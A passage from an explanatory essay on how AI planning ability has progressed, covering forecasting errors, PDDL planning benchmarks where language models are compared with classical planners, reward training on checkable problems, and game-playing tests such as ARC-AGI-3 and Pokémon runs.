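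How long it took to remove the need for known rules depends heavily on the starting year. It took three years measured from AlphaGo, but 28 measured from 1991, when Richard Sutton published Dyna, a program design that learned a model of its surroundings and planned with it. The choice of starting year can therefore be used to argue that obstacles fall quickly or that they fall slowly. If the count starts from early work on the problem, as it does with Dyna, the obstacles that remain in general planning are already old, because people were writing about most of them in the 1970s.

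The choice of rows also matters, because laboratories pick problems that look reachable and usually publish nothing when one turns out not to be. The 2016 survey put beating the best players of Angry Birds, a mobile game about knocking down towers, only three years away. No major laboratory appears to have announced a program that can do it, and hardly anybody remembers the forecast. People also remember forecasts selectively. They repeat Coulom's because it was so far off, whereas Hsu's is nearly forgotten. The survey is less exposed to this selection because its list of milestones was fixed before anybody knew the answers, and its results for games are mixed. Two milestones were met early or nearly so, and at least two seem to have passed their forecast dates unmet.

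Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the rest when machines could do every occupation. The questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts were 45 years for the first and 122 for the second. Forecasts were also about 30% shorter when respondents were asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% instead of the chance by a given year. A median of 12.4 years from a few dozen people is therefore far from precise to a tenth of a year.

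Still, the individual forecasts give a rough idea of how wrong an informed person can be. Coulom and Hut each predicted a wait about five times too long, and Simon predicted a wait for chess four times too short. If errors that large are possible in both directions, one expert's forecast of "ten years" could turn out to be anything from two years to forty. Typical errors are presumably smaller, since these are the famous ones, although Simon's 1965 forecast is already off by a factor of three and the error is still growing.

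The programs in the table removed the obstacles one at a time, and usually a different program removed each one. MuZero learned without being given the rules but needed a full view of the game, AlphaStar coped with hidden enemies but needed human examples, and Dreamer learned from a modest amount of practice but with altered controls. An office move presents all of these obstacles at once. Where a simulator and a score were available, the programs took between one and five years to remove an obstacle that AlphaGo had left. For problems without them, the table has only one completed case, the driverless car, which took thirteen years from a working demonstration.

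## Testing plans for formally stated problems

The first end point, solving any fully stated problem, is the closest of the three to playing a game, except that the system has had no practice in the subject area. In recent years researchers have mostly tested large language models this way. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, so they can read a description of a problem that is new to them.

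### A small problem, its plan and its checker

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here is one action from a delivery domain, followed by a task with a truck, a package and two cities:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
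  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))

(:objects truck1 - truck  package1 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at package1 paris) (connected paris london))
(:goal (at package1 london))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders for objects. The precondition lists the facts that must be true before the truck can drive. The effect adds the fact that the truck is in the new city and removes the fact that it is in the old one. The domain also needs actions for loading and unloading, which have the same form.

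A plan for this task has three steps. To check it, a validator such as the program VAL keeps a list of everything that is currently true and works through the steps in order:

| Step | Facts it needs | Fact it adds | Fact it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load package1 into truck1 | Both are in Paris | package1 is in truck1 | package1 is in Paris |
| Drive truck1 to London | truck1 is in Paris; the cities are connected | truck1 is in London | truck1 is in Paris |
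| Unload package1 | package1 is in truck1; truck1 is in London | package1 is in London | package1 is in truck1 |

If a needed fact is missing from its list, the validator rejects the plan. A plan that omits loading the package would pass the driving step but fail at unloading, because the package would not be in the truck. After the last step, the validator checks that the goal is on the list. Any plan that passes is accepted, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

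Checking a plan takes one pass through it, but finding one can be extremely hard. With ten packages, five trucks and ten cities, each package can be in any city or truck and each truck can be in any city, which makes about 6 × 10^16 states. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, point out that planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method solves every case quickly.

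Classical planners derive their search guidance from the rules themselves. Many of them estimate how far a state is from the goal by assuming that actions never remove facts. Under this assumption, a truck that has driven to London is also still in Paris. For the task above, one such estimate, called h_add, counts one action to load, one to drive and one to unload, for a correct total of three. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared h_add with the true length of the shortest plan in three domains. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had designed for the same purpose. So a classical planner has a fairly good value function without training, as long as somebody has written down the rules.

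### Why testers hide the names

A language model might solve the delivery task without planning, because it was trained on many texts in which people load a truck before driving it. Testers therefore replace every name with a random string, so "drive" might become "k3vq" and "truck1" might become "o8z". A classical planner does the same work on both versions, since it only checks whether symbols match. If a language model solves the original but fails the renamed version, it was relying on what the words mean.

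Renaming leaves the structure of the rules unchanged, so a model that has seen many delivery problems might still recognise one from its structure alone.

### Failures from 2022 to 2024

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test that shaped opinion on this subject for several years. Its best-known part has 600 problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. The problems are small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. InstructGPT-3, a 2022 model from OpenAI, solved 6.8% of them, and its successor GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

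GPT-4 was also bad at predicting the effects of actions, a simpler task that planning depends on. The team gave it a starting state and a list of executable actions, and asked for the resulting state. It answered correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4 could not reliably apply the stated rules for moving five blocks on a table, whereas MuZero had learned a usable model of Go without being told the rules.

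By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the 600 problems. When misleading words replaced the real names, no ordinary language model reached 5%. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the misleading words back raised its score only to 10%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

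That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week:

| Blocksworld test | Best ordinary language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 small problems | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading names | Under 5% | 52.8% |
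| The same, with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 larger problems, plans of 20 to 40 steps | Not reported | 23.6% |

In a second domain, Logistics, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% when the names were replaced with random strings. It cost $42 per hundred problems, against 65 cents for GPT-4o, an ordinary model from the same company. The team called these results a "quantum improvement" but still a long way from solving the benchmark, and performance on the larger problems supports that view. For forecasting, the jump matters more than the level it reached. Scores with hidden names had stayed near zero for two years as models grew steadily larger, so a forecast that extended that trend in August 2024 would have been badly wrong a month later.

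### Training on problems with checkable answers

The jump seems to have come mostly from a change in training. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, but Valmeekam and his co-authors guessed that the method resembled AlphaGo's, with pieces of written reasoning in place of moves. Other developers have since described their own methods, which share a basic design.

The developer starts with an ordinary language model and collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a score, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common version then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

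advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts somewhat more likely and those in the six failures somewhat less likely. If attempts in which the model double-checks a step or backs out of a dead end succeed more often, it learns to do these things more often, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

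Like AlphaGo's self-play, this training uses only the final result as a signal, which gives the model far less to learn from than AlphaGo Zero got from its search. A reasoning model also has no opponent that improves along with it. Self-play automatically produces games of about the right difficulty, but here somebody has to find problems that the model solves some of the time. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, much as MuZero learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge.

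When in use, a reasoning model does any searching in the text it writes, because it has no separate procedure like AlphaGo's tree search.

Formal planning suits this kind of training well because a program can generate any number of new tasks and a validator can score the attempts. A developer that wanted a high score on PDDL problems would therefore have plenty of practice material. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes such training, with feedback from a planning solver as the signal.

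### Language models against the best classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested later reasoning models on much harder tasks. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench, and a classical planner's plans for some tasks had more than 1,000 steps.

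Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In the 2026 version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners and a winner at the 2023 competition, solved 234.

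| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names hidden | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
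| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of eleven tasks is too small to mean much. It solved four more Transport tasks with the names hidden than with them visible, which suggests that luck can change a score by several tasks. The lead also depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern many times, and 22 fewer in Rovers and Sokoban. Between them, the three classical planners solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. It is fair to conclude that the best language model had caught up with a good classical planner, which is enough to contradict what most planning researchers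 believed in 2023.

The ability appeared suddenly in OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20, but none with the names hidden. GPT-5, from that August, solved 205, and 152 with the names hidden. Corrêa and his co-authors attribute the jump to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, which is plausible, since four months of ordinary progress could hardly explain it.

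Some of the plans are very long. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps for a problem in Miconic, where the task is to run a lift. A system would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake. The steps are repetitive, so this accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds, but the models of 2022 could not have done it.

Gemini's reasoning, which Google lets users see, shows that with the names hidden the model repeatedly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. Hiding the names lost it seven of 141 tasks in the domains it did not recognise and seven of 104 in the ones it did. If its success came mainly from remembering familiar puzzles, the domains it did not recognise should have suffered much more. Familiarity may have helped somewhat, but it cannot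 explain most of the result.

The language models need far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Gemini wrote more reasoning when the names were hidden, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens for one task.

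A language model is also not guaranteed to return a valid plan, or to find a plan when one exists. Users can catch and discard invalid plans with a validator, which takes little computation, but they have no similar remedy when the model misses a plan. Many classical planners will eventually find a plan if there is one, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they consider classical planners still clearly ahead at that task.

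Weaker models still depend on familiar names. When Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the Blocksworld vocabulary, the share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. In *EvoPlan* (2026), models that planned directly solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems. But *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that renaming caused only a mild loss when models had to work out positions several moves ahead in 35 formally described games. Misleading dictionary words did the most damage in those games and random strings the least. The order was reversed for o1-preview, although its test with random strings also changed the format of the problems. Corrêa's figures suggest that the penalty shrinks as models improve. With the names hidden, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer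 tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues still cited an older finding that leading models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems. Corrêa's results show that this figure is out of date.

### How far ahead the models look

A valid plan does not show how the model found it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of search in models' reasoning. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used another language model to turn each of 9,696 reasoning texts into a tree of the moves considered.

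The deepest line in each tree went 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, while earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look between four and six moves ahead. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the team controlled for that, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees influenced the choice of move. They gave every position a simple score, h, based on features such as three in a row, and computed the value of a position from the tree as

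V = (1 − w) · h + w · (best value among the next positions)

where "best" means best for whoever is about to move. If w is 1, the value comes entirely from the ends of the tree, as it would in a chess program. If w is 0, the player judges each move only by the position immediately after it. For every language model, the w that best predicted its moves was close to zero.

An experiment on three of the models supported the same conclusion. Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move and asking the model to decide again changed its choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When the team restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate result, the figure dropped to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference, so the models mostly didn't use it to choose their moves.

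The study covers one small game and leaves out GPT-5 and the other commercial models that show users only a summary of their reasoning. The human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves, so the comparison with people is only rough. Looking only a short way ahead may be sensible for a system whose predictions get worse the further ahead it looks.

A short-sighted model can still produce long plans if it knows a recipe. Corrêa and colleagues saw that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks and takes no lookahead. Sokoban has no such recipe, because a box pushed into a corner stays there and the mistake may matter only fifty moves later. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) cites Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which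 makes it as hard as classical planning in general. Rovers fits this explanation less well, because a planner can usually deal with its goals one after another. The model may struggle there because it has to keep track of many rovers, instruments and locations at once.

### Judging a step and knowing what is possible

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that planning tests mix two separate abilities. One is judging single steps: whether the truck can unload now, and what will be true afterwards. The other is working out what is possible at all, such as whether the package can ever reach London, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. (In the delivery task, the package must at some point be in the truck.)

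The team gave open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 1,040 questions of eight types. They then compared statistical accounts of which model answered which question correctly. The account they preferred gives each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first part and 30% on the second answers correctly 28.5% of the time, and perfecting the first part would raise that only to 30%.

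Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge whether a plan works, but barely changed the ability to work out what could ever become possible. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models in the study, correctly answered 93% of the questions about whether a plan works, but only 7% of those about which actions could ever become possible. It scored 57% on related questions about which facts could ever become true. Giving it a complete list of the reachable states raised that score to 70%. Asking it to write a program to generate the list lowered the score to 35%, mostly because its code described the problem wrongly.

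This fits an earlier result for o1-preview. Valmeekam and his co-authors gave it 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution. It recognised 27 as unsolvable, and for 54 others it produced a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong.

The largest models in Huang's study have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and the team accepts that larger models may behave differently. Gemini's results suggest either that larger models do behave differently or that many planning problems barely need the second ability. Testing a model of Gemini's class on Huang's questions would be an easy way to find out which is true, but nobody seems to have done it.

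### Actions that overlap

The plans discussed so far consist of one action after another, but in most real projects several things happen at once. If telephone lines take 15 days to install, and desks take 10 days to arrive and 2 to assemble, an office is ready in 15 days instead of 27 if someone orders both on the first day. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 problems of this kind, with 5 to 100 actions each. When the models wrote the schedule themselves, accuracy fell from 96% with 5 actions to 5% with 100.

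That collapse makes current systems look weaker than they are. The team used small, cheap models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. It also counted a schedule as correct only if it finished in the shortest possible time, so a 100-action schedule that ran one day over would have failed. In many of the failures, the model didn't write out a complete schedule. When models did, most of the details tended to be right, so part of the difficulty was producing such a long answer.

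The same models did far better when they only had to describe the problem. They listed the actions, durations and dependencies, and a standard scheduling program, CP-SAT, worked out the timetable. Accuracy was 83% with 100 actions and 94% on average. When they described the problem in PDDL2.1 instead, a version of PDDL for actions that take time, accuracy with 100 actions was zero, because each dependency required several statements and the models usually left some out.

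In another test, set in a kitchen, accuracy with CP-SAT fell from 99% to 46% when the problem changed while the plan was under way. It recovered to 84.5% when the models updated only the parts that had changed instead of rewriting the whole description.

### Models that write planners or call them

Anybody who simply needs a plan should probably use such a combination. The language model turns an ordinary description into a formal one, and a solver searches for a plan. *EvoPlan* combines Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning and solves 74% to 79% of the renamed Blocksworld problems on which direct planning scored zero. Another arrangement runs the language model in a loop with a verifier, which rejects invalid plans until the model produces a valid one. Valmeekam and his co-authors cite earlier tests in which ordinary language models reached 82% on some of the Blocksworld problems this way. Every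 plan the verifier accepts is correct, but the loop may never produce one.

A language model can also improve the planner itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal, as h_add does. For each domain, they generated a pool of candidates and kept the one that did best on training tasks. They put the functions into Pyperplan, a slow planner written for teaching. With DeepSeek-R1's functions, Pyperplan outperformed Fast Downward running commonly used heuristics, even though Fast Downward is much faster software.

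None of this counts towards the first end point, which does not allow a system to hand the problem to a classical planner. It is less clear whether a system that wrote its own search program from scratch should count. The test would then measure the system's programming, which is arguably part of planning. The errors in Qwen's programs show that writing such a program is not an easy way to pass.

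### How close the first end point is

The version of the claim that language models cannot plan that PlanBench supported in 2022 is now false for formally stated problems. The models in these studies are still some way from the first end point, which requires valid plans for 95% of the problems that existing methods can solve. At least 282 of Corrêa's 360 tasks are solvable, counting the better result in each domain between Gemini and the best classical planner for that domain. Gemini solved 245, so its success rate on solvable tasks is at most 87%, or at most 82% with the names hidden.

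The shortfall comes mainly from Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. In Rovers, LAMA, another classical planner, solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16. The overall shortfall has been shrinking quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245, and stronger models have come out since.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Even o1-preview, at 42 cents a problem, was far cheaper than a specialist's time, though it was wasteful compared with a free planner.

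Nobody has properly tested the remaining requirement, that the subject areas be new to the system. All eight of Corrêa's domains come from a public competition, and most developers do not disclose what they train on, so the models may have seen these domains in training. A stricter test would use domains invented after a model's training has ended and kept private. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark takes this approach with games whose rules the player must also discover.

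## Testing planning in games never seen before

Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions can't plan until she has some idea of how it behaves and what its designer wants her to achieve. She presses keys to see what moves, guesses the goal, and then looks for a sequence of moves that achieves it. If the sequence fails, she has to decide whether she planned badly or misunderstood the rules. A PDDL solver doesn't have to work out the actions or the goal, because the task's files state both. MuZero learned the rules it needed, but this took years' worth of play. A new game that lasts ten minutes tests whether a system can manage with a few dozen observations, which is closer to the position of a manager facing her first office move.

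### From stated rules to hidden ones

In the early 1990s, Barney Pell wrote Metagamer, which played chess-like games that another program had just invented. Stanford University started a yearly competition in general game playing in 2005. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) defines the field as building programs that can interpret the rules of a new game at runtime and learn to play it competently, without being programmed specifically for it. Although the games were new, the Stanford organisers sent each program the full rules in a formal language shortly before play, so it could simulate every move correctly from the start. The winners soon relied on Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo later did.

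A general video game playing competition followed in 2014, using simple arcade games. Its organisers kept the rules hidden, but in the main contest they let programs call a simulator that showed the result of any action, so a program could search well without learning the rules. Entrants did far worse in a later contest without the simulator.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 of these games without giving them the simulator. At each step the model received the rules in English, a map drawn in text characters and the available actions, but no record of its earlier actions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, won no runs on 477 of the 540 levels. The team then tested nine models on six of the games, alongside older kinds of program. These included Olets, which had won the original competition and uses the simulator to search, and PPO, a standard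 method of learning by trial and error.

| Game (share of runs won) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 | Olets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens: shoot invaders | 80% | 28% | 100% | 64% |
| Boulderdash: dig past falling rocks and enemies | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Escape: find a way out | 96% | 60% | 68% | 12% |
| Sokoban, computer-generated levels | 68% | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| Sokoban, levels by human designers | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
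| Zelda: fetch a key while avoiding monsters | 76% | 64% | 76% | 8% |
| Average of the six | 54% | 39% | 54% | 16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the search programs were strongest overall. Yet olets and Gemini 3 Flash have the same plain average, even though olets had a perfect simulator and Gemini is a fast, cheap model that kept no memory between moves. The language models failed most clearly at Boulderdash, which none of the nine won even once. In that game, digging in the wrong order can trap the player under rocks, and the enemies move quickly.

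### Popular games rebuilt for testing

To find games that people choose to play, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, sampled 7,500 from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam. They kept popular ones that a person could play within a few minutes and that needed little specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rebuilt 100 of them as simple browser games and corrected faults that human players reported. Each game took about half an hour to make, so the team can keep adding new ones. The team keeps 90% of the games private.

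In one study, 106 people each played ten games, for two minutes a game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, got the same two minutes of game time. Because the models respond slowly, the game paused every second while the model chose its actions for the next second. The model received recent screenshots and a description of the game, and it kept a scratchpad. Even so, the best model reached only 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people.

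That figure is a geometric mean, which near-zero scores lower sharply. The models scored under 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, and between 10% and 30% on most of the others. A model that scored 30% on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 10%, but an ordinary average of about 20%. The gap between the models and humans is large by either measure, and it was widest in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. Slow reactions may explain part of the gap, since each model had to choose its actions a full second ahead, but it isn't obvious that slow reactions would hurt most in those games.

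### ARC-AGI-3 and how it counts actions

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also come with no description or written instructions. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, released the benchmark on 25 March 2026. Its games are turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. In one, the player gets through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate mechanisms. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game, and notes that later levels recombine what the player learned in earlier ones.

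Finishing a level is only part of the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, counts every action from the player's first contact with the game, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. For each completed level, ARC Prize compares that count with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, the system scores 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 4%, so a program that tries everything until something works scores close to zero. Later levels carry more weight within each game, and the overall score is the average across games.

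The human baseline is stricter than a typical person could meet. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among only those who completed it. ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "humans score 100%", but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

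Besides the 25 public games, there are 55 "semi-private" and 55 private ones. ARC Prize runs commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending those games to the companies' servers. Its contracts forbid the companies from keeping the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some information may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses for a competition between open-source programs.

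The launch announcement gave the best AI score as 0.26%. An April revision of the benchmark's paper reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why Astra has two scores

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and works the same way for every company's models. It shows the model the game, accepts an action, and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One carries over the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long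 so the model can continue from the summary.

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Its researchers found that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, while Sol wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own tests of Astra:

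| Model and games | Standard or original harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, most reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, reasoning set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at full effort. Oddly, within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as with "low" (17.5%). Perhaps a model that reasons little in private puts more of its thinking into the notes it keeps.

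Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

For general planning, though, the 99.9% figure is more informative. The end points concern complete systems, and an employer would have no reason to erase a planner's memory after each step. The adapter gives Astra no hints about the games. It preserves only what Astra has seen and worked out while playing, and the human testers could remember their own thinking too. Retaining reasoning and summarising a long history are general features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products. This weakens the complaint, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt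 optimization". A better objection is that outsiders cannot read the retained reasoning, so they cannot check how Astra reached its plans.

Another reason for caution is that, although the games were new to Astra, the type of game may not have been. Developers can practise on the 25 public games and make thousands of imitations. Sol scored higher on the public games than on the leaderboard, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder. This could be a faint sign of such practice, or it could be chance, since ARC Prize scores single runs. A result achieved by training on imitations would still have value, because people also bring years of experience with other games to a new one, but it would make success on a very different kind of game less likely.

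Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At those prices, Astra would far exceed the cost limit for all three end points.

### Turning a game into a program

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

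Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In the game with the mechanisms, it invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stood for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured parts. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, or the turn number, the player's position and the direction it was facing. These notes serve the same purpose as a PDDL file, except that Astra had to discover the objects and the effects of actions for itself.

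In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For the maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added one that covered the rules of combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened on the screen, so a wrong rule would show up as a mismatch. Astra could then search its own model of the game. This may make up for the short-sightedness that Chen and colleagues found in language models playing four-in-a-row, because a search program looks as many moves ahead as its computing time allows.

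Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had already studied this approach in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and some recorded play, and it wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, applied a chosen move and recognised the end of the game. Gemini revised the program until it reproduced the recorded play, and Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves. The team tested ten games, including four it had invented, and half of the ten had hidden information. In nine games, the program and search together matched or beat Gemini choosing moves directly.

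Even small models can use the method. A program called The Duck won the first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June, in ARC Prize's open-source competition. According to ARC Prize, it uses a small language model that turns the game's state into Python variables and treats each game as an interactive coding problem.

A world model written in code has a great advantage over one stored in a network's weights, as MuZero's was. If a player sees a key open a door once, one line of code can apply that rule to every key and door in the game, whereas a network usually needs many examples. But this only works when the rules can be written down. The rules of a puzzle game can be, because a designer already wrote them as a program. No short program produces a landlord's behaviour, and if a model wrote one, most of it would be guesswork.

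### Pokémon and other commercial games

Commercial games last much longer than these puzzles, but a success means less the more help the system had. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, its harness read data directly from the game's memory and kept a map of explored areas. Separate copies of the model, with their own instructions, found routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles. The run took about 800 hours, while a child can finish the game in a small fraction of that time without this help.

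Later models have needed less. OpenAI lists several successes for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the first two of them shown on video streams:

- It finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the original Pokémon games, with a harness that gave it only the picture on the screen.
- It beat Slay the Spire, a card game of fights and gradual deck-building, by operating the computer through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
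- It completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.
- It beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the period its training data covers.

Pokémon and the first Slay the Spire are so well documented that a model may know the maps, the best cards and the solutions before it starts. Slay the Spire's sequel is better evidence because no guide to it could have been in the training data, although anyone who knows the first game already understands much of the second. OpenAI also chose which runs to mention and does not say how many failed. These runs show that a model can keep playing a game for a long time without special tools, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn a long game with no prior knowledge of it.

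### Togelius's argument after Astra

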